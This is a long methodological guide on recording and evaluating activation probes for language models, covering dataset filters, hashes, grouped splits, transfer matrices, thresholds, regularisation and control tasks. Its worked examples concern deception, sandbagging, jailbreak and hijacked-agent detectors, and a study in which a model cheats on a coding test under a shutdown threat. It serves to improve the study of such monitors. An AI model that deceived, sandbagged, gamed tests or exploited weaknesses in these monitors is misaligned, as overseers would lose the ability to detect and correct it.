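A cue that predicts the label may still contribute little to the probe's score. To test this, Rathmayr and colleagues compared answers only with others of similar length, and the AUROC of their best probe fell from 0.894 to 0.881. When they compared only answers from the same model, its AUROC averaged 0.857 across the six models. Differences in length or writer therefore explain only a small part of the probe's performance. They also tested length alone on each task. Its AUROC was 0.712 on question answering but about 0.5 on the other two tasks, a difference that a pooled figure can hide.

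A probe that passes tests for specific cues may still rely on a cue that nobody thought to test. On Gemma 4, Cooney's probe was almost perfect on all three of von Klinski and colleagues' cue tests (likelihood, obedience and agreement with a persona's stated belief) but scored 0.171 under the shared persona prompt.

### Filters, counts and the exact file

Filtering examples can affect what a label means as much as the labelling rule does. Von Klinski and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 expand a small set of human-written questions. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the three models they studied, then judged the answers, and the first author checked the remaining ones. They kept a question only if all three models gave a correct answer as an assistant and a clearly false one as the persona. This left 8,916 answers, or 1,486 questions with two answers from each model. A probe that does well on these clear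 cases may do worse on the discarded ones. Readers need the number of examples before and after each filter to judge how selective the filtering was.

Teams should save the final counts for each class, source and split when they run the experiment. Jayabahu didn't keep the exact class counts for the main comparison, so couldn't give confidence intervals for it. Small classes are also easy to miss in a large total. For example, the RAGTruth test set includes 450 answers from GPT-4, but only 42 of them contain unsupported claims.

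The record should also identify the exact file by its hash. The SHA-256 algorithm turns a file into a string of 64 characters, and changing even one byte produces a different string. A hash would have revealed the altered line endings that reversed Noël's result. The team should hash the final file, after all filters, because the hash or version number of the original source doesn't identify what they kept.

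Each row needs a permanent ID, because a hash shows that two files differ but not where. It also needs to list the pair it belongs to, its source, its writer and its label. Rathmayr and colleagues didn't save the writer with their predictions, so they recovered it from the order of the rows. They then confirmed that labels and tasks agreed on all 2,700 rows, but they acknowledge that two rows with the same label and task could still have been swapped.

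Sharing a dataset lets other teams check their code before they try anything new. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) describes training a probe on the same instruction pairs as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. It reports that the probe matched their result on role-playing data, with an AUROC of 0.963. The team then trained probes for Chinese models.

### Data that a team cannot release

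When a licence forbids copying a dataset, the team can publish the row IDs, its own labels if the licence allows, and a script that builds the final file from the original source. Anyone with access to the source can run the script and compare the resulting file's hash with the team's.

In *Lie detection and language models*, philosophybear used transcripts of people telling truths and lies, from a database that requires an access agreement. To avoid identifying anyone, the blogger made up passages in the same style. Readers can see from such examples what the data look like but can't compute results from them, so the record should clearly mark them as invented.

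Publishing hashes or activations instead of a dataset's text can still reveal some of the text. If a team publishes a separate hash for each row, someone can guess a short answer, hash it and see whether it matches. A single hash for the whole file is much harder to attack this way. With activations, anyone who has the model can match unpooled vectors from the embedding output to their tokens.

For hazardous material, such as questions about weapons, a team may be able to use a public dataset. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) uses WMDP, a public benchmark of questions about hazardous knowledge. If the team has to write its own prompts, it can publish the labelling rule, harmless examples in the same format, the counts and the cue checks, and let a trusted outside group inspect the rest.

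In most of these cases, the team can still release a table with one row per example, giving the probe's score, the label, the length and a code for the source. Rathmayr and colleagues released scores for each example because their training activations were too large to share. With such a table, readers can recompute the AUROC, compare examples of similar length and look for sources with unusual results. They can't refit the probe or check whether the labels are right.

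## Recording the held-out and transfer splits

A dataset's table of examples also needs a split column showing how the team used each example. An AUROC of 0.95 supports a different claim depending on whether the team measured it on the examples used to fit the probe, on new examples of the same kind, or on examples from another topic.

### Four roles for data

| Split | What the team may use it for |
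|---|---|
| Fitting | The probe's weights and bias, a mean-difference direction, and any centring or scaling |
| Selection | The layer, pooling, type of probe, regularisation and threshold, or the strength in a steering experiment |
| Same-distribution test | A score, once all these choices are final |
| Transfer | A score for each named change in the data, again with every choice final |

A transfer set becomes a selection set if a team uses it to pick a layer. Suppose a probe has learned nothing relevant to a transfer set of 50 positive and 50 negative examples. Its AUROC will vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.058. If trying every layer amounts to ten independent attempts, the best AUROC will average about 0.59. A larger set reduces this bias, but the team has still chosen a layer to suit this particular target, which someone applying the probe to unlabelled data can't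 do.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested how well truth probes transfer between kinds of truth. Their main collection, FLEED, has separate sets of fictional, logical, empirical, ethical and definitional statements. On Llama-3.3-70B, they chose the layer, pooling method and probe type that gave the best average AUROC when they trained on one FLEED set and tested on another. The transfer scores within FLEED therefore partly reflect this selection, but the bias is probably small because each set has at least about 1,200 examples. Because they chose layer 33 for its transfer within FLEED, another layer might have done better on the sets outside FLEED, where transfer often failed.

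A team can use separate questions for selection and testing but still draw both from the same datasets. *How well do truth probes generalise?*, an earlier forum study, fitted about 1,500 probes on Llama-2-13b-chat, compared them on validation questions from 18 datasets and reported results on test questions. The best probe recovered 92.8% of the accuracy of probes trained directly on each dataset. This figure describes performance on new questions from the same 18 datasets, and it could be lower on another dataset.

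### Keeping related examples together

Suppose a team writes 250 facts in four templates each, such as "Rome is the capital of Italy" and "Italy's capital is Rome". It splits the 1,000 statements at random, with 800 for fitting and 200 for testing. A test statement has no sibling in the fitting data only if its three siblings are all in the test set too. The chance of this is

199/999 × 198/998 × 197/997 ≈ 0.008

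so about 99% of test statements have a sibling in the fitting data. On average they have 2.4 of the possible three.

If versions of the same fact appear in both the training and test sets, the probe can score well by recognising facts. With 800 examples and 4,096 numbers in each activation, a linear probe can usually fit any labels, even random ones. If the team labelled each fact by tossing a coin, the probe would still tend to predict the assigned label for a test statement whose activation resembled those of the training statements about the same fact. A grouped split prevents this by putting all four versions of a fact in the same set, so the coin-toss labels would give an AUROC of about 0.5.

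Splitting siblings with opposite labels between the fitting and test data can instead make a probe look worse than it is. If the true half of a contrast pair is in the fitting data and the false half is in the test data, a probe that detects the fact will tend to label the false half as true.

The grouping key is the column that determines which examples stay together when the data is split. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) put 1,000 factual questions to each Gemma 3 model in the study twice, once with an instruction to answer honestly and once with an instruction to lie. Kumar stratified the splits by label, which keeps the classes balanced but doesn't keep the two answers to a question together. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the test set appears to contain 241 answers to questions on which the lie succeeded and 159 to questions on which it failed. Both would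 be even numbers if the test set had both answers to each of its questions, so the split probably separated some pairs. Readers could check this in the released code, but they wouldn't need to if the paper named the grouping key.

Grouping by fact still leaves the same templates on both sides of the split. The team can hold out 50 facts and one template to test new facts and new wording separately.

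| | Three familiar templates | One new template |
|---|---|---|
| 200 familiar facts | 600 statements for fitting | 200 that test new wording |
| 50 new facts | 150 that test new facts | 50 that test both |

A record of a simple grouped split could read:

> We grouped the statements by `fact_id` and used 150 of the 250 groups for fitting, 50 for selection and 50 for testing. All four templates of a fact are therefore in the same split. `splits.csv` gives the `item_id`, `fact_id`, `template_id` and split of every statement.

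The file is safer than a random seed, since the same seed can produce a different split if the rows are in another order.

### Cheating probes and held-out conditions

The choice of grouping key determined whether the probes succeeded or failed in *Emotion steering moves cheat*, a 2026 forum post about Gemma-2-2B. The model gets a coding test that it has already failed seven times, a threat of shutdown and a forbidden way to fake success. The author ran three versions of this task with various steering settings, for a total of 17 conditions. Probes were then fitted to predict from the last prompt token whether the model would cheat. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the seven layers tested.

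| What the author held out | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Random fifths of the samples | 0.80–0.90 |
| One of three subsets of the samples | 0.71–0.82 |
| One whole condition | 0.49–0.52 |

The author attributes this to the probes learning to recognise the conditions, which had cheating rates from 0% to 56%. This is plausible because samples from one condition appear to share a prompt and steering. If so, their activations at the last prompt token are the same apart from rounding, and no probe could tell which of those samples will cheat.

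The explanation may be incomplete. If every condition had the same number of samples, ranking the samples by their condition's published cheating rate would give an AUROC of only about 0.75. The probes scored higher, so the probe experiment may have used different samples or labels from those behind the published rates, or the activations may have varied within conditions.

Identical activations could also force the AUROC to 0.5 if the author calculated it separately for each held-out condition. That does not seem to have happened, because the same procedure gave 0.65 to 0.80 for labels that describe how the model framed the task. The evidence is still weak. It covers one small model, two language-model judges agreed only moderately on what counted as cheating (a kappa of 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement), and LessWrong's automated filter rejected the post.

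### Saying what changes

"Out of distribution" means only that the test data differ from the training data in some way. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026), probes did reasonably well on a new dataset from the same domain, such as a second set of factual questions, but did not consistently do well on a new domain, such as mathematics. A record should therefore state what changes and what stays fixed, covering at least the topic, template, language, speaker, behaviour and source model.

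Whatever stays the same across the splits can explain a perfect score. In *Rift*, a small single-author study, Nyoma (2026) collected honest and false answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct about 12 facts in each of three topics: geography, science and history. A probe trained on any one topic had an AUROC of 1.000 on each of the other two. But every lie followed a role-play prompt that began "Let's play a fiction game", and every honest answer followed a short, direct question. Checking only for the word "game" would presumably work just as well. Nyoma acknowledges this and also tested lies from a bluffing game with a different prompt.

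| What changes | What stays fixed | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Role-play template, language, model | 1.000 |
| Language, from English to four others | Capital-city facts, model | 1.000 |
| Model family | Role-play template, the 24 facts | 0.933 |
| Template | Model family, the 24 facts | 0.873 |
| Template and model family | The 24 facts | 0.821 |

The template may not account for all of the gap between 1.000 and 0.873, because the probe's inputs also differed. For the first row, Nyoma fitted the probe directly on the activations. For the other rows, Nyoma replaced each activation with a list of its similarities to the activations of 48 neutral prompts, so that different models could be compared.

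The honest prompts were also shorter than the deceptive ones. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts to match, the AUROC of a probe transferred from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to near 0. The AUROC for transfer between Qwen and a third model, SmolLM2, stayed at 0.87 to 0.90. Nyoma found that the padding had an unusually large effect on Phi-3's activations and treats the Phi-3 result as unresolved.

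When two things change at once, a failure can't be attributed to either. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) describes a safety filter that compares texts and doesn't use activations. At a threshold that produced no false alarms on 192 harmless replies, the filter flagged 69 of another 192 harmless replies from one model. Both the request templates and the source formats had changed, and the paper reports that its results don't show which was responsible.

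Naming the behaviour may not be enough either. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.606 for a probe trained on Apollo Research's role-playing data and tested on sandbagging. In the pooling study described earlier, probes scored well below chance on the same transfer. "From role-playing to sandbagging" fits both experiments, so readers also need the model, the site and the exact responses to understand the difference.

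A transfer set can have an entry like this:

> Transfer set 2: topic changes from geography to chemistry. Templates, language, writer, behaviour and model stay fixed. Used for no choices.

### Reading a transfer matrix

A transfer matrix has one row for each training set and one column for each test set. Kumar published matrices for four sizes of Gemma 3 and three datasets: the factual questions, role-played deception, and answers that contradict what the model appears to believe. This is the matrix for the 27-billion-parameter model.

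| Trained on | Factual questions | Role-play | Contradicted beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 1.00 | 0.460 | 0.147 |
| Role-play | 0.774 | 1.00 | 0.222 |
| Contradicted beliefs | 0.402 | 0.502 | 1.00 |

The diagonal gives each probe's score on held-out examples from its training dataset. All three scores are 1.00, so the probes work well on their own datasets, and the low scores on other datasets are failures of transfer. If a probe scored 0.6 on the diagonal, its low scores on other datasets might only mean that it was a poor probe.

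A matrix for a second property can be a useful comparison. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested methodology probes and numerics probes on the same three domains. The methodology probes mostly transferred well, although one pair reached only 0.58 in one of the two models. The numerics probes were near chance except in some pairs with distinctive digit formatting. So the change of domain alone can't explain why the numerics probes failed.

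Transfer can also work better in one direction than the other, which an average of the two scores would hide. In Kumar's matrix, the probe trained on role-play scores 0.774 on factual questions, while the probe trained on factual questions scores 0.460 on role-play. This can happen even if the datasets share a useful feature. Suppose dataset A has a positive example at (1, 5) and a negative one at (−1, −5), while dataset B has positives at (1, 1) and (1, −1) and negatives at (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The first coordinate separates the classes in both datasets, but the second does so only in A. The mean-difference vector from B is (2, 0), which ranks A's examples perfectly. The one from A is (2, 10), which relies mostly on the second coordinate and has an AUROC of only 0.75 on B.

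An AUROC of 0.147 means that the probe scores an honest answer above a deceptive one in about 85% of pairs. Reversing the sign to report 0.853 would rely on the target's labels, because the team knows only from them that the sign is wrong. Kumar's results for the same transfer at the other sizes show how reversing the sign could go wrong.

| Gemma 3 size | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
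| From factual questions to contradicted beliefs | 0.217 | 0.215 | 0.753 | 0.147 |

A team that reversed the sign after seeing the two smaller models would have scored 0.247 at 12 billion parameters. Reversing every score below 0.5 also makes useless probes look slightly useful, since it would raise the average score of a probe at chance from 0.50 to about 0.55 with 50 examples in each class. A team that sets the sign with labelled target data should do so on a selection split, test on other examples and say that it adapted the probe to the target.

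Reversed scores also need their own category. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) includes written rules for classifying transfer results, which is good practice. But after seeing the data, the team added a rule that counts any AUROC below 0.60 as near chance, even if its whole confidence interval is below 0.5, so a probe that ranks examples backwards would look the same as one that ranks them at random.

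The labels can make a reversal likely. In one dataset from Ying and colleagues, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so the user expects false statements, and the team therefore labels true statements as lies. They trained a probe on this dataset, tested it on FLEED, where false statements are the lies, and got an AUROC of about 0.28. A probe that had learned only factual truth would score close to 0, and one that had learned honesty in a sense common to both datasets would score close to 1.

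### Changes of style and of layer

Kumar also tested the factual-question probes on answers in eight styles, such as pirate talk, poetry and sarcasm. For each style, the model answered 200 questions honestly and 200 deceptively. The average AUROC across styles was 0.652 for the 1-billion-parameter model, 0.759 at 4 billion, 0.609 at 12 billion and 0.485 at 27 billion. The probe for the largest model had scored 0.993 without a style instruction.

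Kumar then added answers in four of the styles to the training data and tested on the other four. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the average on these unseen styles was 0.983. Kumar concludes that the narrow training data caused the earlier failure, but the layer also changed between the two experiments, from 27 to 34.

| Probe for the 27B model | Layer | Mean AUROC on the four unseen styles |
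|---|---|---|
| Trained without styles | 27 | 0.485 |
| Trained without styles | 34 | 0.921 |
| Trained with four other styles | 34 | 0.983 |

Most of the improvement appears before any styled answers are added to the training data. The fair comparison is between the last two rows, where the gain is 0.062. Kumar explains that the layer changed because it was selected again during the augmented training. Readers would need to know which examples were used to select it, because the unseen styles are a transfer set only if they were not used in that selection.

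The new layer may not fully explain the difference between the two experiments' results. The 4-billion-parameter model's unaugmented probe scored 0.542 on the robotic style in the first experiment and 0.993 in the second, but Kumar reports a change of layer only for the larger model.

### Two readings of failed transfer

A failed transfer may mean that the model has no common direction for the property, or that one exists but the training data didn't isolate it.

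Kumar favours the first reading. To rule out a poor choice of layer, Kumar refitted each source probe at the layer that worked best for the target. At 27 billion parameters, the mean score on other datasets fell slightly, from 0.602 to 0.574. The 0.602 is puzzling, because it should equal the average of the six off-diagonal entries in the matrix, which is 0.418. The argument also has a gap, because refitting on the same source data at another layer can't find a common direction if a different direction fits those data better at every layer.

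Ying and colleagues argue for the second reading. Their probes scored above 0.95 on held-out examples from the domains they were trained on and transferred well within FLEED, but mostly failed on the pretend-dishonest dataset and on sycophantic answers, where the model abandons its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. A probe trained on FLEED typically scored about 0.55 on these two kinds of lying. A probe trained on all domains together did well on every one, so a single direction could separate the classes in all of them.

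A joint probe can work on every domain in its training data without finding a feature they share, so this result doesn't show transfer. Suppose that the first number in an activation separates the classes in domain A and is constant in domain B, while the second does the reverse. The direction (1, 1) then works in both domains by adding two unrelated features. Ying and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why steering with their general direction made a model's answers slightly worse, while most domain-specific directions improved them. To find out whether the joint probe had learned a shared feature, a team would have to test it on a domain left out of training.

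Yoo and Skapars offer more direct evidence on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They computed the 100 principal components of the role-playing activations, the directions along which these activations vary most. Then they searched for a small set of these components that would let a probe trained only on role-playing data work well on a target.

| Probe | Insider trading, report | Insider trading, confirm | Sandbagging |
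|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted on role-playing, full activations | 0.706 | 0.874 | 0.606 |
| Fitted on role-playing, components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | – | 0.832 |
| Fitted on role-playing, components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | – | 0.662 |
| Fitted on the target, all 100 components | 0.936 | 0.950 | 0.869 |

(The two selection methods made little difference in the middle column, where the original probe already did well.)

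The role-playing data therefore contained a direction that worked on the harder targets, but ordinary fitting did not find it. Yoo and Skapars call the second row an upper bound on transfer, "not an unbiased OOD estimate", because target labels guided the choice of components. The third row is a fairer estimate because a language model chose those components from descriptions of role-playing examples, without access to the targets. Neither method establishes that one direction works for all deception, since the search picked different components for each target and the study covers only one model and one training set.

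Comparing the directions from two datasets by cosine can also mislead. Ying and colleagues found that most of their directions had cosines near zero, even between definitional and empirical truth, where transfer reached 0.99. They propose a version that takes account of how much the test activations vary:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_A·Σw_B / √[(w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B)]

where w_A and w_B are the two probes' weights and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. Take w_A = (1, 10) and w_B = (1, −10), and suppose that the two numbers in the activations are uncorrelated, with variances of 100 and 0.01. The ordinary cosine is −0.98, but the weighted one is +0.98. The probes disagree only about a number that barely changes, so they rank most examples in the same order. In the team's data, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variance in transfer scores, compared with 56% for the ordinary one.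 It doesn't replace a transfer test, because calculating it requires a probe trained on the target.

### Ranking and thresholds

A probe can rank examples equally well on new data even though its threshold no longer works. Suppose the scores of harmless examples in the selection split are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 1.64 then flags 5% of them. In a new domain where every score is higher by 1, the AUROC stays the same, as in the introduction's example, but the threshold flags 26% of harmless examples.

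*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) reports almost this pattern for probes on 20 domains, which give 380 pairs of different training and test domains. The average AUROC was 0.952 within domains and 0.943 across them. With a threshold set for 5% false positives, the median false positive rate in another domain was 7%, but the 95th percentile was 26% to 31%. A team that tested only one or two new domains could easily miss these high rates.

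Real users' prompts can differ from curated ones in the same way. In *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a jailbreak detector whose threshold was set for a 5% false positive rate on curated prompts flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model. The threshold was set using 200 prompts, so chance alone could plausibly put the true rate anywhere from about 2% to 8%, but not as high as 11.6%.

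*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes for harmful requests, trained on base models, kept a similar AUROC on models derived from them. But thresholds did not transfer between datasets, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

A probe's ranking and threshold can also both fail. The probes in *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) had AUROCs of at least 0.996 on the original contrast between harmful and harmless requests, but 0.701 to 0.860 on 70 closely matched pairs. At the original thresholds, they flagged 48 to 69 of the 70 harmless requests in these pairs as harmful.

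AUROC covers all thresholds, so it can also understate a loss in performance at the strict ones that detectors need. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports the share of harmful examples a probe catches when 10% of harmless ones raise false alarms. On one dataset, a probe trained on the model it was tested on caught 82.0%, while one transferred from other models caught 55.4%, a larger gap than in AUROC.

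Choosing a new threshold for each target answers a different question from keeping the old one. *Latent Undertow* (2026) trains probes on 28 datasets at a time, tests them on the twenty-ninth and keeps the threshold at a probability of 0.5. As the paper explains, adjusting the threshold on the held-out dataset would test the probe together with the adjustment. A team may reasonably want both results, and can record them separately:

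> We set the threshold to 1.64, which gave 5% false positives on 1,000 harmless selection examples. The same threshold gave 26% false positives on transfer set 2. After we reset it on 200 labelled examples from transfer set 2, the false positive rate on the remaining 800 was 6%.

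## Recording the fit, the controls and the uncertainty

A threshold applies only to one fitted probe, and two teams can fit quite different probes to the same activations and labels. Each setting in the table can change the probe or its scores.

| Setting | What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Estimator | Logistic regression, mean difference or another method | Each can give a different direction |
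| Centring and scaling | The formula, the statistics and the examples behind them | Other statistics give other scores |
| Regularisation | The value and the full formula it belongs to | The same number can mean very different penalties |
| Intercept (the bias b) | Whether the team fitted one and whether the penalty covers it | Without one, the boundary must pass through zero |
| Class weights | The weights, or "none" | With unequal classes, they move the threshold |
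| Solver | Name, library version, tolerance and iteration limit | A solver that stops early returns other weights |
| Seed | Its value and what it controls | It may not affect the fit at all |
| Saved probe | w and b, and whether they apply to raw or scaled activations | Readers can score new data without refitting |

Regularisation causes the most confusion. It penalises large weights, which stops a probe from relying too heavily on quirks of the fitting data. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, choose the weights that minimise

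(1/n) Σ loss + (λ/2)‖w‖²

where n is the number of examples, the sum runs over them, and ‖w‖ is the length of w. A larger λ means a stronger penalty. The documentation page scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression*, for the library that many probing teams use, instead describes a setting C, for which larger values mean a weaker penalty. The two are related by λ = 1/(nC), so with 1,000 examples the default C = 1 corresponds to λ = 0.001.

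Other authors add the penalty to the sum of the losses instead of their average, which makes λ equal to 1/C. Version 1.10 of scikit-learn replaces C with alpha, which equals 1/C. Its formula averages the losses but also divides the penalty by n, so alpha is n times the λ of Gao and colleagues. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), a study of deception probes, reports λ = 1. With 1,000 examples, that could mean C = 1 if the losses were summed or C = 0.001 if they were averaged. The study also standardised activations "across the dataset", which could mean the fitting examples alone or the test examples as well.

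The choice of penalty affects results. Gao and colleagues compared a tuned penalty with a fixed one equivalent to scikit-learn's default, on six models and six datasets. Tuning raised accuracy at the best layer by 3.1 percentage points on average.

Defaults also change between versions. Before version 0.22, scikit-learn's default solver was liblinear, which penalises the intercept along with the other weights. The later default, lbfgs, ignores the random seed, so a team that refits on the same split with five seeds gets the same probe five times. The tolerance and iteration limit matter most when there is no penalty. If a probe can then separate the fitting data perfectly, scaling up its weights always reduces the loss, so the result depends on when the solver stops.

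A full description fits in a few lines:

> We fitted a logistic regression in scikit-learn 1.8.0 with the lbfgs solver, an L2 penalty with C = 0.01 (λ = 0.1 on the average loss, n = 1,000), the default tolerance and iteration limit, an unpenalised intercept and no class weights. We standardised each entry with its mean and standard deviation in the fitting split. `probe.npz` holds these statistics and the weights for raw activations.

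### Weights for the raw activations

Standardising subtracts an entry's mean μ_j from each value h_j and divides by its standard deviation s_j. A probe fitted on the result gives the score

s = Σ w_j (h_j − μ_j)/s_j + b

Collecting the terms that multiply h_j turns this into

s = Σ (w_j/s_j) h_j + (b − Σ w_j μ_j/s_j)

The weights for raw activations are therefore w_j/s_j, and the new bias is the expression in the second bracket. For example, with w = (1, 1), b = 0, means of 20 and 1, and standard deviations of 10 and 0.5, the raw weights are (0.1, 2) and the raw bias is −4. An activation of (30, 2) standardises to (1, 2) and scores 3. The raw weights and bias give the same score, 3 + 4 − 4 = 3.

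If a team forgets the division and steers with (1, 1), the code still runs, but the cosine between (1, 1) and the correct probe direction is only 0.74.

A mean difference computed on standardised activations needs the opposite correction: because it is a displacement, each entry must be multiplied by s_j to recover the raw mean difference. If s = (10, 0.5), a displacement of (1, 1) in standardised units is (10, 0.5) in raw ones. The team should record which conversion it applied, because cosines between directions mean little unless both are in the same units. Gao and colleagues disclose that, when comparing how stable directions are, they left one method's directions in standardised units and converted the others.

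### Between a classifier and the mean difference

Regularisation also determines how close a probe's direction is to the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured what this does to probing and steering. They used a formula that moves gradually from one kind of direction to the other:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ v

Here v is the mean difference, Σ is the covariance of the activations within each class, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, the formula gives little weight to directions in which examples of the same class vary a lot, as a good classifier should. When λ is very large, the covariance hardly matters, so w_λ points nearly along v.

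For example, let v = (1, 1), and let the two entries be uncorrelated with variances of 1.9 and 0.1. The second weight is 19 times the first when λ = 0 and 2.6 times the first when λ = 1. The two weights are almost equal when λ = 100.

Sadeghi and Becker express λ as a multiple of τ, the average variance of an entry within a class. This matters because τ is about 0.01 in their Llama model and 4,000 to 7,000 in their Gemma model. On raw activations, λ = 1 would therefore be about 100τ in Llama but less than 0.001τ in Gemma. The Llama setting would give a direction close to the mean difference.

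They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it at a layer about 44% of the way up, with 14 directions for each model and concept. For truthfulness, they used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, with 408 questions to estimate the directions and 409 to test them. For sentiment, they used 2,000 Yelp reviews, split equally between estimation and testing. They measured probing by AUROC, and steering by how far the model's preference moved towards true answers or positive words with the side effect on unrelated text held fixed.

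| Concept and model | Best AUROC | λ for best probing | λ for strongest steering | Steering at λ = τ, relative to v | The same, with matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.960 | τ–3τ | 316τ | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.961 | τ | 100τ–316τ | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.968 | 0.3τ–τ | 32τ | 0.64 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 0.981 | 3τ | 32τ | 0.76 | 0.22 |
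| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.966 | 3τ | 32τ | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 0.978 | τ | 10τ–32τ | 1.00 | 0.54 |

(A range covers the values that were within one standard error of the best.)

In all six cases, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing was. The same was true in 59 of 60 combinations of model, concept and layer. In Gemma, the mean difference was nearly useless as a probe, with AUROCs of 0.596 and 0.631, but it still steered the model.

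The exact steering optimum is much less certain. In the main runs, the probe and the steering prompt used different texts. When Sadeghi and Becker matched them, the best λ was still higher for steering than for probing, but the relative effects in the last column changed a lot. An intermediate direction had steered sentiment 27% to 56% more strongly than the mean difference in the main runs, but this gain disappeared in two of the three models with matched texts.

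They also transferred directions from one model to another using linear maps fitted on neutral text. The probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance AUROC, and the mean-difference direction kept 44% to 93% of its steering effect.

These results cover directions computed from the formula, not trained probes. The direction found by logistic regression also approaches the mean difference as the penalty grows, provided that the intercept is unpenalised. On standardised activations, it instead approaches the standardised mean difference, which in raw units gives weights of v_j/s_j². Describing a probe as "strongly regularised" is therefore no substitute for reporting the penalty and the scaling and saving the weights.

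### Which explanation each control removes

A high AUROC can come from the probe, the text or the search for a good layer, and no single control covers all three.

| Control | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | A leak or a search that produces high scores from nothing | Any real cue that predicts the label |
| Control task | A probe that succeeds by memorising identities | Cues in the text |
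| Random directions | A separation that almost any direction would give | Cues that the chosen direction shares with the labels |
| Untrained model | Information that needs no training to be readable | What the trained model does with the information |
| Text-only classifier | Simple cues in the wording | Cues that need a better reader |
| Asking the model | The need for a probe | Whether the model's answer is honest |

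In a shuffled-label control, a team refits the probe on shuffled labels and tests it on held-out examples. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports this control for probes that predict a model's final answer to multiple-choice questions. An attention probe reached 88.0% accuracy with real labels and 28.2% with shuffled ones. The shuffled-label figure is for the best layer, which could explain why it is slightly above the 25% expected by chance with four options.

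The random-label control in *Reasoning Theater* doesn't support the paper's conclusion that the probe reads information out instead of computing the answer itself, because even a probe that does a lot of computation can't predict random labels on new examples.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, dealt with this by making the random labels learnable. They studied part-of-speech tagging with ELMo, an early language model. In their control task, each word gets one random tag, which it keeps wherever it appears. A probe can therefore succeed on new sentences, but only by memorising which tag belongs to which word. They define

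selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the network is much better at memorising. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe was 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but 5.4 points less selective.

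*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes a control task only as random labels assigned to inputs. A reader following that description could shuffle labels example by example and lose the property that makes the task learnable. Experimenters should therefore record what each random label is assigned to, such as a word, a fact or a position.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts this idea to probes that predict whether copying a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will let a model answer correctly. States from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which keeps the success rate at each position but removes any other link between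 states and labels. The real probes beat this second control by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama and 0.263 on Qwen. Each control probe used the same penalty as the real one, so the difference can't be due to different penalties.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to selectivity because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control task, so the control rewards pure memorisation and doesn't resemble language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works through a prompt. It scored 74.5% on the control task, which made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. This is probably because a language model's own representations can help with the control task, so success there can't be attributed to the probe alone.

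### Trained probes and borrowed directions

Memorisation is a concern for a probe trained on labelled examples from the test distribution, but not for a mean-difference direction built from a few contrast prompts and applied to another dataset, because that dataset's labels were not used to build it. However, many directions would separate the dataset's two classes, because the classes differ in format, length and much else. The right control is a set of directions built in the same way but without the concept, such as Noël's differences with random signs.

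*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) used a simpler control, random directions that matched the statistics of the real one at the same layer. The real direction may outperform these too easily, because a random direction need not resemble the ways in which prompts differ. Random directions are an even weaker control for a trained probe, which will nearly always outperform them because it can pick up any cue that predicts the labels it was fitted on.

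### Comparisons with the text and the model's answer

An untrained model with the same architecture but random weights still gives different words different vectors, so a probe may be able to recognise words like "awful" from these alone. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, reports that a probe on a randomly initialised BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews above chance. Testing findings against randomised networks eliminated some and shrank others considerably.

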